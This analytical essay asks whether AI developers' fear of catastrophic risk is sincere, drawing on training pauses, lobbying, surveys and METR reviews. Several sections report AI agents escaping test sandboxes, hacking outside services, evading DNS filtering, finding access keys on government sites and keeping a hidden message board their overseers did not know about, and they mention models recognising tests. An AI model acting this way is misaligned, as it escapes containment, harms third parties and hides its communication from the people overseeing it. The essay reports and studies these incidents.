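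Amodei's statement that he mostly agreed with Coxon is first-hand, but he gave up little by making it. He had published his own call for a slower pace the day before, and he rejected the measure that would have hurt Anthropic most, a temporary ban on improving models, which Coxon had raised as a possibility. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," so he could agree about the danger while his company kept competing.

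## What companies did when caution was expensive

Executives who delay a model give up their shareholders' money and perhaps their company's lead, whereas an employee who resigns over AI gives up his own money. A delay can therefore show how much executives would give up to avoid a disaster. It is weaker evidence if the company lost little by it, if the executives could end it without telling anyone, if nobody outside could check it, or if it helped the business anyway.

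### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August 2026. In July its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI did not name. It also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, was a "Critical" hacking risk under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller runs, other research and product work continued.

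Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of its size. The extra monitoring it adopted costs more, because it adds an average of 20% to the computing that some parts of training need. If those parts cost $5 billion a year, OpenAI would spend another $1 billion a year, which is more than it would need to spend if it only wanted good press.

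The framework had committed OpenAI to pause development when a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI kept that promise, although it could have called the early evidence inconclusive. But by 11 September, 24 days after announcing the pause, it had released GPT-6 Astra. Customers were using the model so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The safeguards may have become good enough in that time, but outsiders had little basis for judging because OpenAI still hadn't published a full technical account of the Hugging Face attack when it announced the pause.

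The shortage of computers also gave OpenAI a business reason to slow down. A computer that isn't training a model may be able to serve a paying customer, so a pause costs less when customers are waiting. Siddiqui reported that Altman had recently told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies.

The second pause is harder to explain that way, because an accident set it off. On 20 September, an experimental agent built to look things up failed to reach a search engine directly. It then exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, to contact a public chatbot. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, and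 decided never to restart the affected training run. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers continued as usual.

Nobody seems to have lost anything in this incident, so there was little to sue over, and fear of damages for what had already happened doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped some of its most important work. Political pressure might explain the pause, which OpenAI announced on 25 September, hours after admitting that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The White House was about to host AI executives on the 29th.

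OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It announced this on 23 October, saying it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). For three weeks, anyone relying on its September statement would have thought training was still on hold. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would be a large improvement on the August procedure, which gave staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to stop a run, but outsiders cannot verify the claim.

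### What Anthropic did alone

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one part of his plan, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators could then check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. The rest of the plan required companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

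Amodei wrote in his second essay that by the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. By then, Anthropic had also taken several other steps on its own. Parekh (2026) lists them in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* and notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Step | What it costs Anthropic | How it also helps the business | Whether Anthropic can undo it | Whether outsiders can check it |
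|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Some secrecy, and the risk of an embarrassing report | Reassures customers and regulators | Yes, unless a law requires them | Partly, if the evaluators can publish what they find |
| Delaying pretraining of the next model from November to January or later | At least six weeks of its lead | Gives it time to protect its weights from thieves | Yes, though a restart can't recover the lost weeks | Only through the evaluators |
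| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Two weeks of faster research per model | Very little | Yes | Only through the evaluators |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Sales of those models | Avoids scandals and lawsuits | Yes, and Anthropic judges when the filters are good enough | Yes |
| Moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, after dozens had already moved | Slower work on new models | Makes its products more reliable | Yes | Partly, from what the staff say |

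The pretraining delay is probably the biggest sacrifice. Amodei said that no security incident had caused it and that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay risked half its lead. He may also extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January (Johnson, 2026, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But a company that was short of chips or engineers could announce the same delay, and outsiders can't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started.

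Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, that rise is worth $77 billion. If the next model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year, delaying it by six weeks would cost about $2.3 billion, so the announcement could have made shareholders much richer. Amodei couldn't have counted on this, and part of the rise may have been a recovery, since the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. But if investors come to expect a higher price whenever Anthropic announces a delay, its delays will stop being costly signals.

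The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. He has a reasonable excuse for the difference, since a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals and a law would make them wait too. Anthropic will also decide for itself which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the pledge almost too small to discuss. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that once AI starts improving itself rapidly, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After the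 second essay, he raised the lower speed in that comparison to 85.

Criticism like his may also have helped bring about the November announcement. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic was losing the support of AI safety advocates it had once counted as its closest allies. It recruits from this group, so it had a practical reason to win them back.

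### Models held back from customers

Anthropic's decision not to release an early version of Claude may be the most expensive example of caution, and it is one of the oldest. The company had trained the model by 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and said in March 2023 that it had held the model back to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic's founders couldn't have known how much they were giving up, and the main account of their motives is their own. But a company that was only pretending to worry would have had little reason to give up being first, especially when few people were paying attention.

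In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, including companies that maintain important software, so they could fix security flaws before criminals found them. This delayed sales to everyone else, but it also introduced the model to some of the world's largest customers and let Anthropic say that its product was too powerful for the public.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar," because OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The timing was awkward, since Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day, when a new model would have been welcome. But the White House meeting was on the same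 day, and a company that had just held back a model would make a better impression there.

Ordinary fear of lawsuits could explain both of the 2026 decisions. If a model breaks into other people's computers, the victims can sue, and OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to pay most of them. The decisions therefore show that the companies take major accidents seriously, as Sacks would expect of companies that courts can force to pay damages. They are weaker evidence that anyone there fears an accident that no one would survive to sue over.

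### Promises that companies changed

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In June, the company argued that a pause by one developer would mainly let another take the lead, and that a meaningful pause would require an agreement among several well-funded companies (Reuters, 2026).

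This is the race argument, and Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023. Since then, its models had come much closer to the point at which it might have to keep the promise. Anthropic still delayed pretraining on its own in November. Its leaders may sincerely want to be careful but prefer to decide for themselves when caution is worthwhile. That leaves outsiders with much less to rely on, because they can't hold a company to its leaders' judgment the way they can hold it to a rule.

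OpenAI has changed its promises too. In 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team within a year, and former staff told *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to that share. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that, on the day OpenAI announced the August pause, it said it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

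A rewrite can make safety rules stricter, as the August changes did. Anyone who writes safety rules for a technology that doesn't yet exist will get some of them wrong. But Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's 2025 clause both made it easier to continue when a rival was close behind, which is when a company gives up the most by keeping its promise.

### Building faster in the meantime

The companies kept buying computers throughout. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Early in 2026, Google's parent company planned to spend at least $175 billion that year, largely on data centers and equipment, and Meta planned to spend at least $115 billion. Contracts for computers don't oblige a company to train a more dangerous model, since the computers can also serve customers or run safety research, but a long pause would make the contracts harder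 to pay for.

Developers have also pursued the kind of AI they fear most. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without people, would give a developer very little time to notice a mistake. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that companies might have to slow down as automated research advanced and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems in May.

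Someone who fears a runaway process could still build part of it, for example to automate safety research, but it is harder to see why they would set a deadline for all of it. OpenAI's deadline suggests that in 2025 its leaders either thought they could manage the danger or gave it little thought. Pachocki's warning came after the Hugging Face attack, so it may reflect a real change of mind.

The companies' record on disclosure is mixed. People who expect to get only one chance with a powerful system should want everyone to learn quickly from accidents with weaker ones. Yet OpenAI didn't disclose the summer's incidents involving government websites until late September. Condon reported that in one of them, OpenAI's agents found keys for programmers' access to Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. The agents had also been leaving each other notes on a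 hidden message board for months before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff didn't know about the board, so some of the delay in disclosure was due to ignorance.

After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. Two of the affected companies didn't know about this until Anthropic told them. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, so the disclosure is good evidence that it wanted to know what had gone wrong and was willing to look bad. As part of its response, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training.

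Google and Meta had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Within hours, Hassabis supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Parekh. ABC News reported that OpenAI said it had talked to Google and Anthropic about pausing. But the pauses that became widely known were OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

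All four companies faced angry politicians and possible lawsuits, so if those pressures were enough to explain the pauses, Google and Meta should have paused too. Belief in the danger may explain part of the difference, though OpenAI also had to repair its reputation after the worst accident. Google and Meta could better afford a delay because they have large businesses besides AI. Their executives may be less frightened, or may have seen no advantage in announcing what they did.

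### What they asked legislators for

Developers who think that lawsuits come too late should want rules that apply before any harm. That belief gives them no reason to oppose liability for smaller harms, which their companies can pay for. Their lobbying just before a legislative vote shows whether they acted on either conclusion.

The first big test was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety plan, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, and Meta objected that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with models they had published. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies asked Governor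 Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it.

Anthropic viewed the bill more favorably than its rivals did, but its position fits poorly with the argument about irreversible errors. In July 2024 it asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before any harm and to rely more on holding companies responsible for catastrophes that had happened. If a catastrophe might leave nobody to hold responsible, the power to act beforehand was the most important part of the bill, and Anthropic had asked legislators to weaken it. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

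In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, including SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Now that the risks are clearer, he wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block their release.

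His explanation is plausible, and a power to block releases could be very expensive for a leading company. But Anthropic was much richer by the time it asked for heavier rules, and could comply more easily than a small rival. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do place their main duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden.

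OpenAI's position has moved back and forth. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By September 2026 he and Amodei were saying that models needed independent testing before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that month, went further, saying that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. The company's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asked governments to require stronger security but put off concrete proposals for slowing development until "soon."

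AI companies and their executives funded both sides of the debate over regulation. In 2025 Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, and OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of such laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Meta set up its own political group to fight state rules. It also refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed.

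In April 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect frontier AI developers from liability when a model contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply if the developer had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. The Future of Life Institute's model legislation would instead make developers strictly liable for harm above similar thresholds.

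A wish to avoid lawsuits can explain why OpenAI wanted this protection, but a fear of irreversible errors can't, since the company could easily pay for a $1 billion accident. The researchers who later paused training may have been entirely sincere, since other people do the lobbying in Springfield. OpenAI therefore looks more like an organization of people with differing motives than one whose leaders consistently act on a single belief.

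Amodei's position in November fits the belief much better. He would add federal rules without weakening tort liability, and he opposes broad federal limits on what states may require. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of the rest of Anthropic's plan, strongly agrees with him on both points. Amodei could have offered to accept regulation in exchange for immunity, as Sacks suspected the developers would, but he rejected that trade.

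The request for antitrust relief is weaker evidence for choosing between the explanations, because frightened developers and developers who wanted to stop competing would both want permission to slow down together. But a cartel would prefer to set its own limit, while developers who only wanted a slower race could accept one from Congress. In November, Amodei proposed five rules, all for legislators to write, including one that would block the training of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. That counts somewhat against the cartel theory, although Anthropic would still try to influence where Congress set the limit.

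## What insiders' belief says about the risk itself

Coxon, Hubinger and many of their colleagues probably mean what they say. An outsider who accepts this still has to decide how much their fear should change her own estimate of the risk. The likelihood ratio here is the probability that they would be afraid if the risk were high, divided by the probability that they would be afraid if it were low. If they would be just as likely to be afraid either way, their fear is no evidence of how high the risk is.

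In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He listed five things to look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their past record. Outsiders can learn something from AI developers' arguments and interests. Agreement and credentials are weaker evidence here than they seem, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

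### What insiders know and stand to gain

Developers' staff see models before anyone else does. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one that its *Risk Report* (2026) calls Model 2. This gave staff a modest head start, since Model 2 was only slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5.

Staff also know where the safeguards are weak. Anthropic lists several of these weaknesses in the same report. Its models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and they may recognize tests more often than it thinks, which would make good behavior in a test weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Their abilities may also change suddenly as the models get larger. Outsiders can now read about these problems, but the people who run the tests have a better idea of how serious they are.

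Some insiders speak against their own interests. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Unfavorable reports from company-sponsored studies deserve to be taken seriously because they are so rare. An employee who says her company's product might kill everyone deserves some of the same attention. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a safety researcher's job depends on there being a danger, while a drug company doesn't benefit from people thinking its drug is deadly.

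Insiders' testimony is most useful when it is specific. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with dangerous biology, and has blocked what may have been attempts to make biological weapons. Such a trial is more useful evidence than Hubinger's figure of above 10%, because another team could repeat the trial but not whatever led to that figure.

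People with access to the same records can still read them differently. The critic, Nathan Calvin, pointed out that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that Claude's break-ins to outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic had the full logs, but it later backed away from the letter and changed its account of what the logs meant. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

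### Who takes these jobs

If people who already fear AI tend to take jobs at AI developers, widespread fear among the staff may reflect who chooses to work there rather than how dangerous AI is.

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of a developer's staff arrived alarmed about AI and will stay alarmed whatever they see at work. The other half arrived with open minds, and 80% of them will become alarmed if the risk is high, but only 20% if it is low. The chance that a randomly chosen employee is alarmed is then 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. An outsider who thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was high should raise that to about 14% after learning that the employee is alarmed.

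She would learn more if she knew the employee's history. If he had arrived with an open mind, the ratio would be 4 and her estimate would rise to 31%, but it would stay at 10% if he had arrived afraid. A calm employee would be stronger evidence than an alarmed one of unknown history, because only 10% of the staff would be calm if the risk were high and 40% if it were low. Meeting a calm employee should lower her estimate to less than 3%. But outsiders seldom hear from calm employees, who have little reason to contradict their colleagues in public.

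Lichtenberg recounts that when Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had previously thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. This change of mind makes his alarm more informative than that of someone who was already worried as a student. However, he mainly revised his view of how soon powerful AI would arrive, which is only part of the case that it will be catastrophic.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport guesses that many AI company employees, along with Altman and Amodei, believe in a Silicon Valley doctrine of salvation through technology, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, many employees would be afraid whatever they saw. Their fear would then be weak evidence of danger, but that wouldn't make the danger any smaller.

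### A thousand worried colleagues

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more by polling the followers, even though each of them is as reliable as he is. The same is true of followers who agree with him only sometimes, if they are as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector."

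In the invented example, if each alarmed employee were separate evidence with a ratio of 1.5, two of them would raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to 20%, ten would raise it to 87%, and a thousand would make her practically certain. But if the other employees rely on the same test results, the same memos and each other, they may be equally likely to share the first one's alarm whether the risk is high or low. She should then stay at 14%, her estimate after the first employee's alarm. Even if the agreement of all thousand were 1.1 times as likely when the risk was high as when it was low, she should only go up to about 15.5%.

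Real colleagues are probably somewhere between these extremes. Axios describes the typical Anthropic employee as spending nights and weekends with similar people, discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. These conversations give employees plenty of opportunity to pick up each other's opinions, but also a chance to find mistakes. Goldman notes that a colleague's agreement adds some evidence if she has listened to someone's reasons and looked hard for objections, because she might have caught an error. An outsider can't easily tell how many staff have done this.

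An independent test could be stronger evidence about the risk than the beliefs of a developer's whole staff, because the result would depend on the model's behavior rather than on what its developers had been reading. Suppose an outside team trains a model to follow a rule, then checks whether it breaks the rule when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. If the chance of finding such violations is 50% when the risk is high and 10% when it is low, a single finding would raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that the risk is high from 14% to 45%. These two probabilities are invented, like the earlier ones, and the team would have to be free to report the opposite result.

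The number of people who repeat a warning in public is even less informative. Lichtenberg mentions the "availability cascade," Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief comes to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the enormous audience for Coxon's posts is no evidence for or against what he wrote.

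### Skill at building and skill at forecasting

AI researchers' credentials show that they can build and study models, but not that they can predict what society will do with those models or how often complicated systems fail. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and warned that, as far as they knew, the respondents had no unusual skill at forecasting. Experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly.

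Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best guide to whom to trust. He gives the example of an astronomer who predicts that a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone alive today could check the calculation, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it happens. People who know no astronomy therefore have good reason to trust an astronomer whose predictions have often been right.

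Nobody can earn trust by accurately predicting extinction, because nobody would be left to give the forecaster credit. Humanity's survival would also show very little about whether the forecast was good, since a person who gives extinction a 10% chance gives survival a 90% chance.

Outsiders can check smaller predictions. Amodei and his colleagues overestimated the danger of GPT-2, which counts a little against their judgment. Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months will be easier to assess by September 2027. But if no takeover has happened by then, he could reasonably say that the precautions he asked for prevented one.

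Researchers have underestimated how fast AI would progress in at least one important case. In 2023, the respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey thought, on the whole, that it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. People who had expected faster progress deserve credit for that, but someone who correctly predicts that a model will soon prove theorems could still be bad at predicting whether it will turn on people.

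### What surveys found

The 2023 survey is still a useful record of what AI researchers thought before the events of 2026. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading conferences and journals, so they reached far beyond the few companies that train frontier models. They gave each person one of three questions about extinction, all of which covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." That is close to what this debate means by an irreversible error.

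| Cause of extinction or disempowerment in the question | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median probability for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from advances in AI overall. Losing control is one way those advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. No respondent gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one version of the question, but the wording evidently affected the answers.

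Wording affected other answers even more. Researchers asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away. When the question covered every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was put, and were much lower if they first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers' mathematical training may protect them from so large an effect, but a median of 5% is only a rough indication of concern.

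Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues reached took part. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions, they described the subject vaguely and offered everyone $50. They looked for signs that those who answered were unusual and found none that would change the results much. On a more general question about AI's long-term effects, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 10% chance. If researchers with that view had been twice as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share among all the researchers would be about 23%, which is still a lot of people.

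A newer survey shows how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but the main reason for the gap may be that people who worry about AI go to events about its dangers. The effect could be larger when people are choosing a career rather than an evening event.

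Professional forecasters are usually much less worried than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave it 0.38%. To find out why such people disagree, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 participants spend weeks examining one another's reasons, in a study published in 2024. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

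The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. They agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of severely harming humanity in that time, and the worried group gave it 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how quickly the danger will arrive. Superforecasters have better records than AI specialists, but those records come from questions that resolve within a few years and have many precedents, so it isn't obvious whose estimate outsiders should prefer.

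### What METR could confirm

Outsiders who can't judge the models can ask whether anyone who doesn't work for the developer has examined the evidence. METR has done some of this at Anthropic. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the models it had in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. It considered irreversible threats separately and argued that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from those too.

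In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

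The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but couldn't check the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

METR's finding is compatible with Hubinger's fear, because it covered the models of a single month and he was talking about the next ten years. If those models were safe mainly because they were weak, their safety is little evidence that stronger ones will be safe. METR therefore gave some independent support to his admission that Anthropic has no adequate plan, but it didn't confirm his estimate of the chance of extinction.

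METR saw much more evidence for two documents it published in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for AI's role in research. METR gave more of its reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

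According to METR, much of this hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. So although insiders know more than the public, they may still not know how dangerous the next model will be.

METR isn't entirely separate from the people it evaluates. Gyges (2026) flatly answers no to the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. He compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

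These ties could make METR too lenient, because it has friends at Anthropic, or too alarmed, because it has friends who fear AI. Its conclusions so far don't clearly fit either bias. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk from automated research was very low. By November, METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed how close the models were to the threshold. METR seems to be making up its own mind, though a reviewer with no such ties would be more convincing.

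METR also ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger from AI agents working inside those companies, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Repeating such comparisons could help explain why staff at some companies are more afraid than staff at others. If similar models behaved equally badly everywhere, the difference in fear would probably come from the companies' cultures.

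### Judging the arguments

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people spend too much time on developers' motives. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on their book's website, they write that the profitability of warnings doesn't affect whether the danger is real. People can learn a little about how far to trust a chief executive from his motives, but to learn whether AI is dangerous, they have to ask how very intelligent machines would behave.

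They are right about this, and the same point applies to their own side. On the same page, they mention that the warnings predate the companies and that a Nobel laureate, a late pope and members of Congress have shared the concern. That argument relies on who holds the belief, and many of those people probably got the idea from the same few writers.

Their book's argument has three main steps: advanced AI will have goals of its own, these will probably be goals nobody intended, and a superintelligence would have both a motive and the means to kill everyone. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, will put the chance of all three at about 51%, while someone who thinks each is 40% likely will put it at about 6%. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce a very large disagreement about extinction, which may help explain why intelligent people's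 estimates differ so much. The calculation assumes that developers build a superintelligence, and it leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a person using AI to make a weapon.

Newport doesn't believe that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven and limited. In his view, the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that companies give hacking tools and few restrictions, then leave running unsupervised for days. He notes that OpenAI examined tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents and found no serious incidents. He thinks the companies could stop developing the dangerous kind and lose almost no revenue.

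Outsiders can follow much of this dispute. Models have improved quickly at mathematics and research, so calling them "limited" is less convincing than it was, though a model that proves theorems may still fail at other things. A clean record among today's coding agents is good evidence about those agents but much weaker evidence about more capable ones. Goldman suggests that listeners who can't assess the technical claims should notice whether each side answers the other's objections, though he adds that a quick, polished answer may show only that the speaker debates well.

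Some steps are too technical for most outsiders to check. For example, whether a monitor would catch a model that was deliberately hiding its aims depends on experiments that most people can't evaluate and on details that developers keep secret. On such questions outsiders have to rely on somebody's word, so they still need to know what that person has seen, whom she works for and whether she reached her opinion independently.
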